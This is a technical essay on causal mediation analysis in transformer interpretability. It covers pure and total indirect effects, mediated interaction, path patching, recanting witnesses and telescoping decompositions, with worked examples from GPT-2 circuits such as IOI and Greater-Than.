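Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for both the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the total indirect effect (TIE). Pearl's natural indirect effect is the PIE, because the input stays at its baseline value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term for the TIE, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who adopted Robins and Greenland's name, "pure indirect effect", for Pearl's quantity. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, an epidemiological study, also combines the PIE and the mediated interaction into a "natural indirect effect". For Y = max(m, b), the natural indirect effect is 1 under Pearl's definition and 0 under VanderWeele's.

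"Natural direct effect" is less ambiguous, since both conventions use it for PDE. This usage isn't universal, though, as Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* allows each natural effect to be either the pure or the total version.

The convention determines whether the natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. VanderWeele uses PDE and TIE, which always do. Pearl uses PDE and PIE, whose sum is the total effect minus INT. Pearl equates that sum with the total effect only for linear models, where the interaction is zero.

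Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, use Pearl's definitions with the sum that belongs to VanderWeele's. Their method speeds up models that process both images and text by discarding image tokens with little effect on the output. For each token they compare its actual value, v\*, with a masked value, 0, and define

NDE = Y(v\*, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

NIE = Y(0, M(v\*)) − Y(0, M(0))

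Both effects start from the same baseline, Y(0, M(0)), so they are PDE and PIE. The appendix nevertheless equates their sum with the total effect, Y(v\*, M(v\*)) − Y(0, M(0)). Subtracting NDE and NIE from the total effect leaves

Y(v\*, M(v\*)) − Y(v\*, M(0)) − Y(0, M(v\*)) + Y(0, M(0))

which is INT, the term the identity omits.

Zheng and colleagues justify the identity by assuming "cross-world independence". This means that, given the text tokens, the output for one setting of the image token and mediator is statistically independent of the value the mediator would take under another setting of the token. The assumption helps researchers estimate unobservable quantities like Y(v\*, M(0)) from data, but it does not make effects additive. Nothing is random in the two worked examples, so the independence holds trivially, yet adding the pure effects gives 2 in both, while the correct totals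 are 4 and 1.

The error can also hide an effect completely. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the NDE and NIE are both zero even though the drug works.

The pruning results don't depend on the false identity, because the layer-wise score that decides which tokens to keep doesn't use the sum of NDE and NIE. It multiplies the size of a gradient by the change in the token's hidden state. With 128 of 1,296 image tokens left, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 88.8% of its benchmark performance. The mistake affects how the method is interpreted, since Zheng and colleagues present it as splitting a token's importance into direct and indirect parts.

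*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* points out that effects all measured from the baseline do not generally add up to the total effect, even when they cover every path. If researchers report each effect as a proportion of the sum of these effects, the percentages add up to 100 but are not shares of the total effect.

### What makes the interaction large

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived a formula for the size of INT in a transformer. An attention head adds a vector h to the residual stream. The bypass adds a vector r, which consists of the stream arriving from the previous layer and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive only the sum, z = r + h. Let Ψ(z) be the output measure as a function of this sum, δ_M the change in h between the corrupted and clean inputs, and δ_B the change in r. If z′ is the stream in the corrupted run, then

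INT = [Ψ(z′ + δ_B + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B)] − [Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′)]

The first bracket is TIE and the second is PIE. Both give the effect of the same step, δ_M, from different starting points. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes between those points, so the interaction depends on second derivatives. When Ψ is smooth, integrating along δ_M and then along δ_B gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. The size of the interaction therefore has an upper bound:

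|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖

The last factor is the strongest curvature in any direction at any point of the parallelogram.

Suppose the stream is a single number, z = m + b, and the later layers square it. With m and b each set to 0 or 1, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, the same as for m + b + 2mb. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives INT = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which is also the bound. If the later layers instead return z up to 1 and level off after that, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the same as for max(m, b). So in these examples the interaction is positive when the later layers respond increasingly strongly as z grows, and negative when they saturate.

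The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when Ψ is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the parallelogram. Patching a whole hidden layer of the fully connected encoder leaves no bypass, so INT is zero and PIE, TIE and TE are equal.

For a single hidden unit of that encoder, the other units in its layer form a bypass, and the curvature formula no longer helps because ReLU has a kink. For example, a later unit that computes max(0, m + b − 1) is an AND gate when m and b are each 0 or 1. Its outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so INT is 1, even though its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. If no later unit switches on or off anywhere in the parallelogram, the network is affine there and has no interaction. Otherwise, the experimenter can compute INT directly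 from the four runs.

Ψ includes the output measure, so changing the measure can create an interaction. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and the mediator and the bypass each add 2 to the logit difference. There is no interaction in logits. If the difference starts at −4, the probabilities of the correct name in the four runs are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and the interaction in probability is 0.28. If it starts at 0, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and the interaction is −0.28. This is another reason to prefer logit differences, although the layers between the component and the logits can still produce interactions.

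### How much it matters in language models

If interactions were negligible, noising and denoising would rank components in the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this with exact patching on all attention heads for five tasks. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.603 for a gender-bias task and 0.513 for Greater-Than. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names with new ones so that no name appeared twice. The rankings had little in common in some larger models, with a correlation of 0.15 for GPT-2 Medium on IOI with new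 names and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

The IOI comparison is the best evidence that the choice of prompts matters, because the model and the task stay the same. It also fits the bound, since similar prompts should produce small changes in both the mediator and the bypass. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Small changes probably also explain why Vig and colleagues found the two indirect effects nearly equal in their sentences about pronouns, where the prompts differed only in "she" or "he".

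Spearman's correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many with almost no effect, whose order may be mostly noise, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the two methods disagree about the heads that matter. On IOI, the methods clearly do disagree about those heads. The table shows some of the 26 heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in 2023 as GPT-2 Small's circuit for the task. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. The figures are average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs with all names replaced.

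| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | TIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

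Name movers, such as L9H9 and L9H6, copy a name to the output. L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads, but its interaction cancels most of this, and noising ranks it only 12th. Denoising ranks L9H6 as the second most helpful head, but noising gives it the opposite sign, which suggests that the model would do better without it. Name movers and most of the backup heads that behave like them have negative interactions, meaning that each contributes less once the rest of the network has its clean values.

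The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that a name has appeared before, and S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Their effects consist almost entirely of interaction. L8H6 has the largest total indirect effect of any head, yet denoising ranks it 133rd. These heads work as a chain. In a corrupted prompt with no repeated name, the rest of the chain carries no information about a repetition, so restoring one head has very little effect.

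Negative name movers shift the output toward the wrong name in both experiments, but less when the rest of the network is clean, so their interaction is positive.

PIE varies so much across prompt pairs that, for 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs the averages are still precise, but the PIE from a single pair could be far from the head's average.

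### Removing the interaction or reading it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against treating INT as contamination and reporting only PIE, because doing so picks up some heads but misses others. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's heads that detect repeated names in its top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high, L5H5 at 19. But noising ranks several name movers and their backups far down the list.

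They also don't recommend choosing prompts so similar that the interaction disappears. When they swapped the names instead of replacing them, the noising and denoising rankings nearly matched, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. One of these heads, L5H5, had ranked second when the names were replaced. The names in a swapped prompt still repeat, so much of what these heads detect is the same in both runs. Agreement between noising and denoising therefore doesn't show that an experiment has found every important component.

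Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead treat INT as a diagnostic. A large value indicates that a component's measured importance depends on the prompts and on the state of the rest of the network. They borrow the idea from Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who object in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance. Clownfish, for example, are all born male, and in each group one male turns into a female, who can have offspring only by mating with a male. The males therefore have no direct effect on offspring and no pure indirect effect through the female. The entire effect is interaction, and it describes how clownfish reproduce.

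Ikram and VanderWeele also use the distinction to separate two kinds of disease. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while its own cause is present. This is mediated interaction. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the gonads, and that damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues. This is pure mediation. Stopping the exposure after the damage would therefore help with reflux but not with radiation. L5H5 resembles the reflux case, since its clean output has almost no effect unless the clean input is also present elsewhere in the network.

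The diagnostic takes fairly little compute. Noising and denoising can share the same two ordinary runs, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small with both methods takes 290 runs for each pair of prompts, compared with 146 for one method. Attribution patching would be a poor substitute where interactions matter, because it uses only the gradient at its starting point.

Interpreting the result is harder. The groups in the table make sense partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do by removing them in combinations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the interactions would be much harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread across many components. Results from artificial transformers may also be too reassuring, because a method could score well on them without being tested on interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked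 129 programs compiled into transformer weights with Tracr, a tool researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of the programs, INT was essentially zero for every component and input pair. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, so most effects add.

Even in the well-studied IOI circuit, interactions of the same sign can have different causes. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, and both depend on the S-inhibition heads. Induction heads supply information that the S-inhibition heads need, whereas negative name movers do more harm when the S-inhibition heads are working. Because INT combines a head's interactions with everything else in the network, Vaidvanathan and colleagues had to patch the heads in pairs to tell these two relationships apart.

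## Effects along chosen paths

Patching two heads together can show that they interact, but not whether one head's output reaches the other directly or through components in between. An ordinary patch changes a component's output for everything downstream. To isolate the effect along one path, the experimenter has to send the patched value to some later components and the original value to the rest.

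### Choosing connections

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines a path-specific effect by selecting connections in the causal graph. The input changes from a′ to a, and every variable computes its usual function, but new values pass only along the selected connections. Along all other connections, a variable receives the value the sender had under a′. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the output.

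Two of the effects defined earlier are special cases of path-specific effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that selecting only the paths through a mediator gives the pure indirect effect, and selecting only the paths around it gives the pure direct effect.

Some questions require a different selection of paths from either of these. Avin and colleagues use the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. A doctor who suspects that antibiotics interfere with AZT would want to know how the drug would affect survival if antibiotics acted on survival only as they would have without AZT. To define this effect, we select every connection except the one from antibiotics to survival.

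A smaller example shows the arithmetic. Let

M₁ = A

M₂ = M₁

Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁M₂

and let A change from 0 to 1. The effect can travel along A → M₁ → Y or along A → M₁ → M₂ → Y. To separate these paths, M₁ has to send a different value over each of its two outgoing connections.

| Value sent from M₁ to Y | Value sent from M₁ to M₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
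| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The total effect is 3. Each path alone gives 1, and the remaining 1 comes from an interaction between the two paths, the product M₁M₂, which is zero unless both carry the change. As with single components, a path's effect also depends on the starting point. If both paths already carry a 1, switching either back to 0 lowers Y by 2.

Without the product term, the path effects would add up exactly. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its connections, and the total effect is the sum over paths. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) uses this rule, due to Sewall Wright, to derive the total effect in a model with one mediator. The rule also holds in the fully connected ReLU encoder as long as the change in the input does not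 switch any unit on or off. The effect along a path through the hidden units is then the change in the input times the product of the weights along the path, or zero if any unit on it is off. Each input number has 256 × 128 × 64 = 2,097,152 such paths to each coordinate of μ.

### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues call M₁ a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it sends its value under A = 1 over one connection and its value under A = 0 over the other. Formally, a recanting witness is a node that the change reaches along a selected path and that has both a selected and an unselected path to the outcome.

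They prove that if a graph contains such a node, no number of ordinary experiments can determine the path-specific effect. If the graph has no such node and no hidden common causes, experiments can determine the effect. In the AZT example, pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Blocking the connection from painkillers to survival therefore has the same effect as blocking the one from AZT to headaches.

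Their proof constructs two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but imply different path-specific effects. In a slightly simplified version, a treatment affects a symptom R, a second symptom V always copies R, and the outcome Y is 1 if either symptom is present. The population consists of three equally common types of people.

| Type | Model 1: R if untreated, R if treated | Model 2: R if untreated, R if treated |
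|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under both models, two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people in a trial would have the symptom. To isolate the effect along R → V → Y, V takes the value it would have with treatment, while R's direct connection to Y carries the value without treatment. In model 1, every person has a 1 in one of these two places, so the share with the symptom rises from two thirds to 1, a path-specific effect of one third. In model 2, type 3 has a 0 in both places, so the share stays at two thirds and the effect is zero. No trial can distinguish the models, because nobody can be both treated and untreated.

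Researchers who study people therefore need further assumptions. Shpitser explains that even trials that randomize both the treatment and the mediator rely on a hard-to-test assumption about how different counterfactual situations are related. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a framework that avoids combining values from two such situations, so that future randomized trials could test its claims. The paper proves that this framework and the older one are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

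In a network, the experimenter can record both values of the recanting witness and send one along each connection. This matters a great deal for transformers, where Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that every mediator has a recanting witness. For example, the residual stream just before an attention head feeds the head and also bypasses it through the skip connection.

They take this as a reason to suspect that patching does not isolate a component's own contribution. I think this confuses two problems. A recanting witness makes an effect impossible to estimate when nobody can observe both of the witness's values, but it doesn't make effects interact. Without the product term in the worked example, M₁ would still be a recanting witness, but the path effects would add up exactly. In a network, the remaining difficulty is the nonlinearity.

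### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to find the circuit GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). The method measures how one attention head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them.

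The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the network on the source input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the target input and store its activations.
3. Run it on the target input again, giving the sender its output from step 1. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from step 2, but recompute the MLPs and the normalization steps. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run it on the target input once more, with every component behaving normally except that the receiver gets the input recorded in step 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes. Compare the output with that of step 2.

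Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In step 4 the sender has its ordinary output again, so the change enters the network only at the receiver. Steps 1 and 2 are the same for every sender, so testing N senders takes 2N + 2 passes.

Wang and colleagues used IOI sentences as target inputs and the same sentences with three unrelated names as source inputs, so this was a form of noising. They started at the output and worked backwards:

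- With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These are the name movers. Patching L10H7 or L11H10, the negative name movers, increased it.
- With the name movers' queries as the receiver, four heads stood out: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. These are the S-inhibition heads.
- With the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver, they found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads.
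- With the keys of the induction heads as the receiver, they found the two previous-token heads.

Some of these results differ greatly from those of ordinary noising. Ordinary noising made L9H6 appear harmful, but along the direct path to the output it is one of the three most helpful heads. This is most likely because later heads change their output when L9H6 changes, and path patching freezes them.

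### Whether MLPs count as part of a direct path

Since step 3 recomputes the MLPs, a "direct" path in Wang and colleagues' sense can still pass through any number of them. Recomputing them can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a head contributes 1 to the logit difference on the target input and 0 on the source input, and a later MLP that takes the head's output as input contributes −1.5 times as much. If the experimenter freezes the MLP, patching the head lowers the logit difference by 1. If the experimenter recomputes the MLP, its contribution also changes from −1.5 to 0, and the logit difference rises by 0.5. Both results are correct, but the second combines the head's direct effect with its effect through the MLP.

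In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP after the first, but could no longer do the task when they removed all of them. So their circuit diagram, which shows only attention heads, leaves out something the model needs.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed the same convention in GPT-2 Medium. They compared IOI with a task in which the model names the colour of an object mentioned earlier, and found that 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same. This is good evidence that the model reuses heads, but it doesn't show whether the MLPs between those heads perform the same function in both tasks.

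In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to name a year later than the start year. They treated every MLP in GPT-2 Small as its own node, and leaving the MLPs out would have hidden the main result. Their source inputs were the target sentences with the start year changed to one ending in 01. They measured the total probability of end years later than the start year, minus the total probability of all other two-digit years.

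Patching each component's direct path to the logits showed that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head mattered most. Patching paths that reach the logits through those MLPs then identified six more heads. For example, finding what acts through MLP 10 meant patching two paths together, one from a component through MLP 10 straight to the logits and one that also passes through MLP 11 on the way. The heads pass on the start year, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

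To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original sentence only to the paths in the circuit and the 01 sentence to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. When they swapped the two sentences, the score fell to −36.6%. A negative score is expected, because a circuit that receives a start year ending in 01 treats nearly every end year as valid.

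### Mediation or amplification

Suppose component A affects the output and component B reads from A. B might relay A's signal, or it might strengthen a signal that A also sends directly. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case mediation and the second amplification, and note that path patching can distinguish them but ordinary patching can't. In the three circuits below, A changes from 0 to 1.

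| | B relays: B = 2A, Y = B | B adds to the signal: B = A, Y = A + B | B scales the signal: B = A, Y = A(1 + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, everything responds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch only A → Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch only A → B → Y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect that needs both paths | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching A gives 2 in all three circuits. Patching only the direct connection separates mediation, where the result is 0, from both kinds of amplification. Patching only the path through B then distinguishes the two kinds of amplification. It changes the output if B adds to the signal, but not if B multiplies it, because the signal from A to the output is still 0. In the multiplying circuit, an experimenter who tested only that path would conclude that B was irrelevant.

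In these small circuits, patching B itself would give the same numbers as patching the path through B. In a real network, B also receives signals from many other components, so patching B would include their effects.

### Nodes, connections and whole paths

Wang and colleagues' method selects a sender and a receiver, but leaves open how the signal reached the sender and where it goes after the receiver. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to complete paths from input to output. They illustrate the idea with a network of two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection:

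G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each path. They give every occurrence its own copy of the input:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only x₃ sends the new input through f₀ and then f₁ and leaves every other path unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this matches Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect.

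For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(s) = s², and let x change from 0 to 1. The total effect is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing the four copies one at a time gives 1 for x₀, 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 4 for x₃, which add up to 8. The remaining 4 comes from f₁ squaring the sum of two signals, since (2 + 1)² is 4 more than 2² + 1². Denoising f₀ as a node changes x₁ and x₃ together and gives 6, while denoising f₁ changes x₂ and x₃ together and gives 9.

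In this network, only one path uses the connection from f₀ to f₁, so patching the connection and patching the path give the same result. In a deeper network, the results differ. In an encoder with 12 blocks, 1,024 of the 4,096 paths run from block 6 directly to block 7, since a path can include or skip each of the other ten blocks.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path by calculating how the change in one component's output alters the next component's output. For a path a → b → c → output, let x_b and x_c be the ordinary inputs to b and c in the target run, let x_a and x′_a be a's inputs in the target and source runs, and let f be the function each component computes. The changes are

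Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

The experimenter adds Δ_c to the final residual stream and computes the logits. In this procedure, b's new output goes only to c. If the experimenter replaced only a's contribution to b's input and then ran the rest of the network normally, b's new output would reach every later component. To remove the path instead of patching it, the experimenter replaces the first line with Δ_a = −f_a(x_a).

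The three methods compare as follows. The counts are for GPT-2 Small, with each head and MLP as one node and without distinguishing between token positions.

| Method | Routes into the chosen part | Routes out of it | Number to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node patching | all | all | 156 |
| Connection patching | all routes into the sender | all routes out of the receiver | 11,611 |
| Path isolation | one | one | about 10¹⁷ |

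Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, object that path patching still replaces only nodes or connections. This is a fair criticism of the sender-and-receiver version, but not of the version in which each path has its own copy of the input. The obstacle, in their view, is that an MLP receives a sum of signals and is nonlinear. They therefore split its output into separate parts and a compensation term:

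mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + Cps(X)

If the MLP squares its input and the two signals are 2 and 1, the equation becomes 9 = 4 + 1 + 4. The last 4 is the compensation term, the same 4 that belonged to no single path in the two-block network. The equation is exact, but Chen and colleagues build their paths only from the other terms. In this example, that would leave out almost half of the MLP's output.

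### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their method to test the standard explanation of induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, these heads predict B. According to the explanation, a previous-token head in an early layer marks B as "the token after A". An induction head in a later layer then attends to a token with that mark and copies it.

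They studied a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. It had one previous-token head, L0H0, and two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6. Each hypothesis listed the paths through the induction heads that supposedly mattered. The listed paths received the original text, and all other paths through those heads received a random text. If the list was complete, the model's loss on each token (a measure of how badly it predicted that token) should have stayed the same.

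Their score is 100% if the loss does not change on any token, and 0% if the hypothesis does no better than giving the random text to every path through the induction heads. They tested it on 100,000 text excerpts.

| Hypothesis | Paths added | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | Keys through the previous-token head, queries and values straight from the token | 28.2% |
| Same-position paths | Routes from a token through any first-layer head at the same position | 48.6% |
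| Longer patterns | Keys and queries can use the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Repetition | Extra routes to the keys of L1H5 | 73.5% |

The standard explanation accounts for less than a third of what the induction heads do. Its parts score higher when tested individually (64.1% for the values, 48.7% for the queries and 53.3% for the keys), because each test left the paths to the other two inputs intact. Many of the tokens on which the patched model did worst were names that had already occurred in the text, which suggested that L1H5 also tends to repeat earlier words, whether or not they complete a pattern.

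A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition, so a higher score means little unless the added paths are few or have a clear purpose. The first refinement seems most convincing to me. A first-layer head that attends to its own position passes on a transformed copy of the same token, so the induction heads can read the token from that head's output as well as from the skip connection. The exact percentages are less certain, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the baseline change in loss as 0.702 in one place and 0.432 in another.

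Even a perfect score shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three reproduce the output exactly, so the hypothesis that the other two do nothing would pass the test.

The way errors are averaged also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the absolute change on each token before averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all sentences before comparing the circuit with the full model, so a circuit whose logit difference was too high on some sentences and too low on others could still appear accurate.

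### The cost of searching

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, since each added block doubles it. At each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can skip attention or use one of 12 heads, then skip the MLP or use it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹² paths in all, or about 10¹⁷, as shown in the table above.

Testing one given set of paths takes much less computation. If selected connections define the set, as in Avin and colleagues' definition, each component needs only its baseline value and its changed value, so a few forward passes are enough. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also save work by using the same replacement input for all the unimportant paths, which lets them compute repeated parts of the formula once.

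Finding the right set of paths takes the most computation. Brunello and colleagues start at the logits and extend paths backwards one component at a time, dropping any partial path whose effect falls below a threshold. They assume that a complete path contributes at most as much as the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. If two long paths share their last few steps, and one raises the output by 5 while the other lowers it by 5, the shared part may appear to have no effect, and the search would discard both.

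On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 47.6% of the connections. Neither figure reflects anything the search included that was not in the circuit. Brunello and colleagues entered the method in a public benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance the discovered circuits preserve. On GPT-2, the method scored 2.24, close to connection patching's 2.30. On the larger model Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35, compared with 1.21 for connection patching and 0.28 for a random choice. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few connections in the larger model.

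The benchmark allows scores only for individual connections, so it is not an ideal test of path isolation. Brunello and colleagues had to score each connection by adding up the scores of all the paths through it, which discards the information that distinguishes their method from connection patching.

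## Dividing a total effect by a telescoping sum

Path effects measured one at a time don't generally add up to the total effect, because their sum leaves out the interactions between paths. To get contributions that do add up, an experimenter can change the parts of the network one after another, leaving each part changed. The contributions then form a telescoping sum that equals the total effect, but their sizes depend on the order of the changes.

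### Switching one part at a time

Suppose an experimenter has chosen K mediators. The input can also affect the output without passing through any of them, and this direct route counts as one more part, so there are n = K + 1 parts. Each part has a switch, which is 0 when the part carries the influence of the corrupted input a′ and 1 when it carries the influence of the clean input a. The procedure is:

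1. Choose an order for the parts.
2. Set every switch to 0 and record the output, F₀, which is Y(a′).
3. Turn on one switch at a time in the chosen order, leaving the earlier ones on, and record the outputs F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₙ, which is Y(a).
4. Credit each part with the change in output that occurred when its switch went on.

The part that goes on at step j therefore contributes

Δⱼ = Fⱼ − Fⱼ₋₁

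and the contributions add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) = Fₙ − F₀ = TE

The intermediate outputs cancel, so the steps add up to the total effect for any function the network computes and any order the experimenter chooses. With a single mediator, there are two parts and two orders, which give the sums TIE + PDE and TDE + PIE.

The intermediate outputs cancel only if each has the same value in both differences that contain it. If an experimenter estimates F₁ on one batch of prompts for the first difference and on another batch for the second, the sum will differ slightly from the total effect.

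The sum is exact for any function, so an exact sum is not evidence that the contributions mean anything. If an experimenter patched the wrong component at an intermediate step, two contributions would be wrong, but their errors would cancel and the total would still be right.

### When one mediator feeds another

If M₁ affects M₂, there are two ways to switch M₁ while M₂ stays on. The experimenter can let M₂ recompute from the new value of M₁, or pin M₂ to the value stored from an ordinary run. Both give exact sums, but the contributions differ even in a network with no interactions. Consider

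M₁ = A

M₂ = A + M₁

Y = A + M₁ + M₂

and let A go from 0 to 1. M₂ goes from 0 to 2 and Y goes from 0 to 4. Now switch M₁ back to 0 and leave everything else on. If M₂ recomputes, it falls to 1 and Y falls to 2, so M₁ contributes 2. If M₂ stays pinned at 2, Y falls only to 3, so M₁ contributes 1. The difference is the effect that travels through both mediators.

| Path | Effect | Part credited if M₂ recomputes | Part credited if M₂ stays pinned |
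|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 1 | direct route | direct route |
| A → M₁ → Y | 1 | M₁ | M₁ |
| A → M₂ → Y | 1 | M₂ | M₂ |
| A → M₁ → M₂ → Y | 1 | M₁ | M₂ |

Recomputing attributes to a mediator all of the effect it passes on, while pinning attributes to it all of the effect it receives. In a chain such as the fully connected encoder, recomputing would therefore assign the entire effect to the first layer, and pinning would assign it to the last.

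Zhou (2020), in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators*, uses recomputed mediators. The mediators have a fixed causal order, in which each one can affect only those after it. Each mediator takes a value computed from its own switch and from the current values of the mediators before it. Let F(s₁, s₂, s₃) be the output when s₁ and s₂ are the switches for M₁ and M₂ and s₃ is the switch for the direct route. With two mediators, Zhou's sum is

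TE = [F(0,0,1) − F(0,0,0)] + [F(0,1,1) − F(0,0,1)] + [F(1,1,1) − F(0,1,1)]

The brackets are, in order, the contributions of the direct route, M₂ and M₁. With K mediators there are K + 1 terms. The direct route goes first, followed by the mediators from last to first. The direct route's term is the pure direct effect, and M₁'s term is its total indirect effect. In the example above, the four outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the contributions are 1, 1 and 2.

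This order is convenient in a network because every intermediate output comes from ordinary noising of several components at once. The experimenter patches the earliest mediators in a clean run to their corrupted values and lets everything later recompute. Other orders can require values that occur in neither the clean run nor the corrupted run. F(0,1,0), for example, requires the value M₂ takes when the input is clean but M₁ is corrupted, which takes an extra run to produce.

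Zhou applied the sum to survey data on 2,969 young Americans to examine why going to college makes people more likely to vote. M₁ was earnings, and M₂ was interest and involvement in civic life. College attendance raised the estimated probability of voting in the 2010 election by 15.2 percentage points. Of this, 10.3 points were direct, 4.2 came through civic interest, and 0.7 came through earnings, including any effect that earnings have by changing civic interest. The earnings effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhou presents the analysis as an illustration because it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences any two of these variables.

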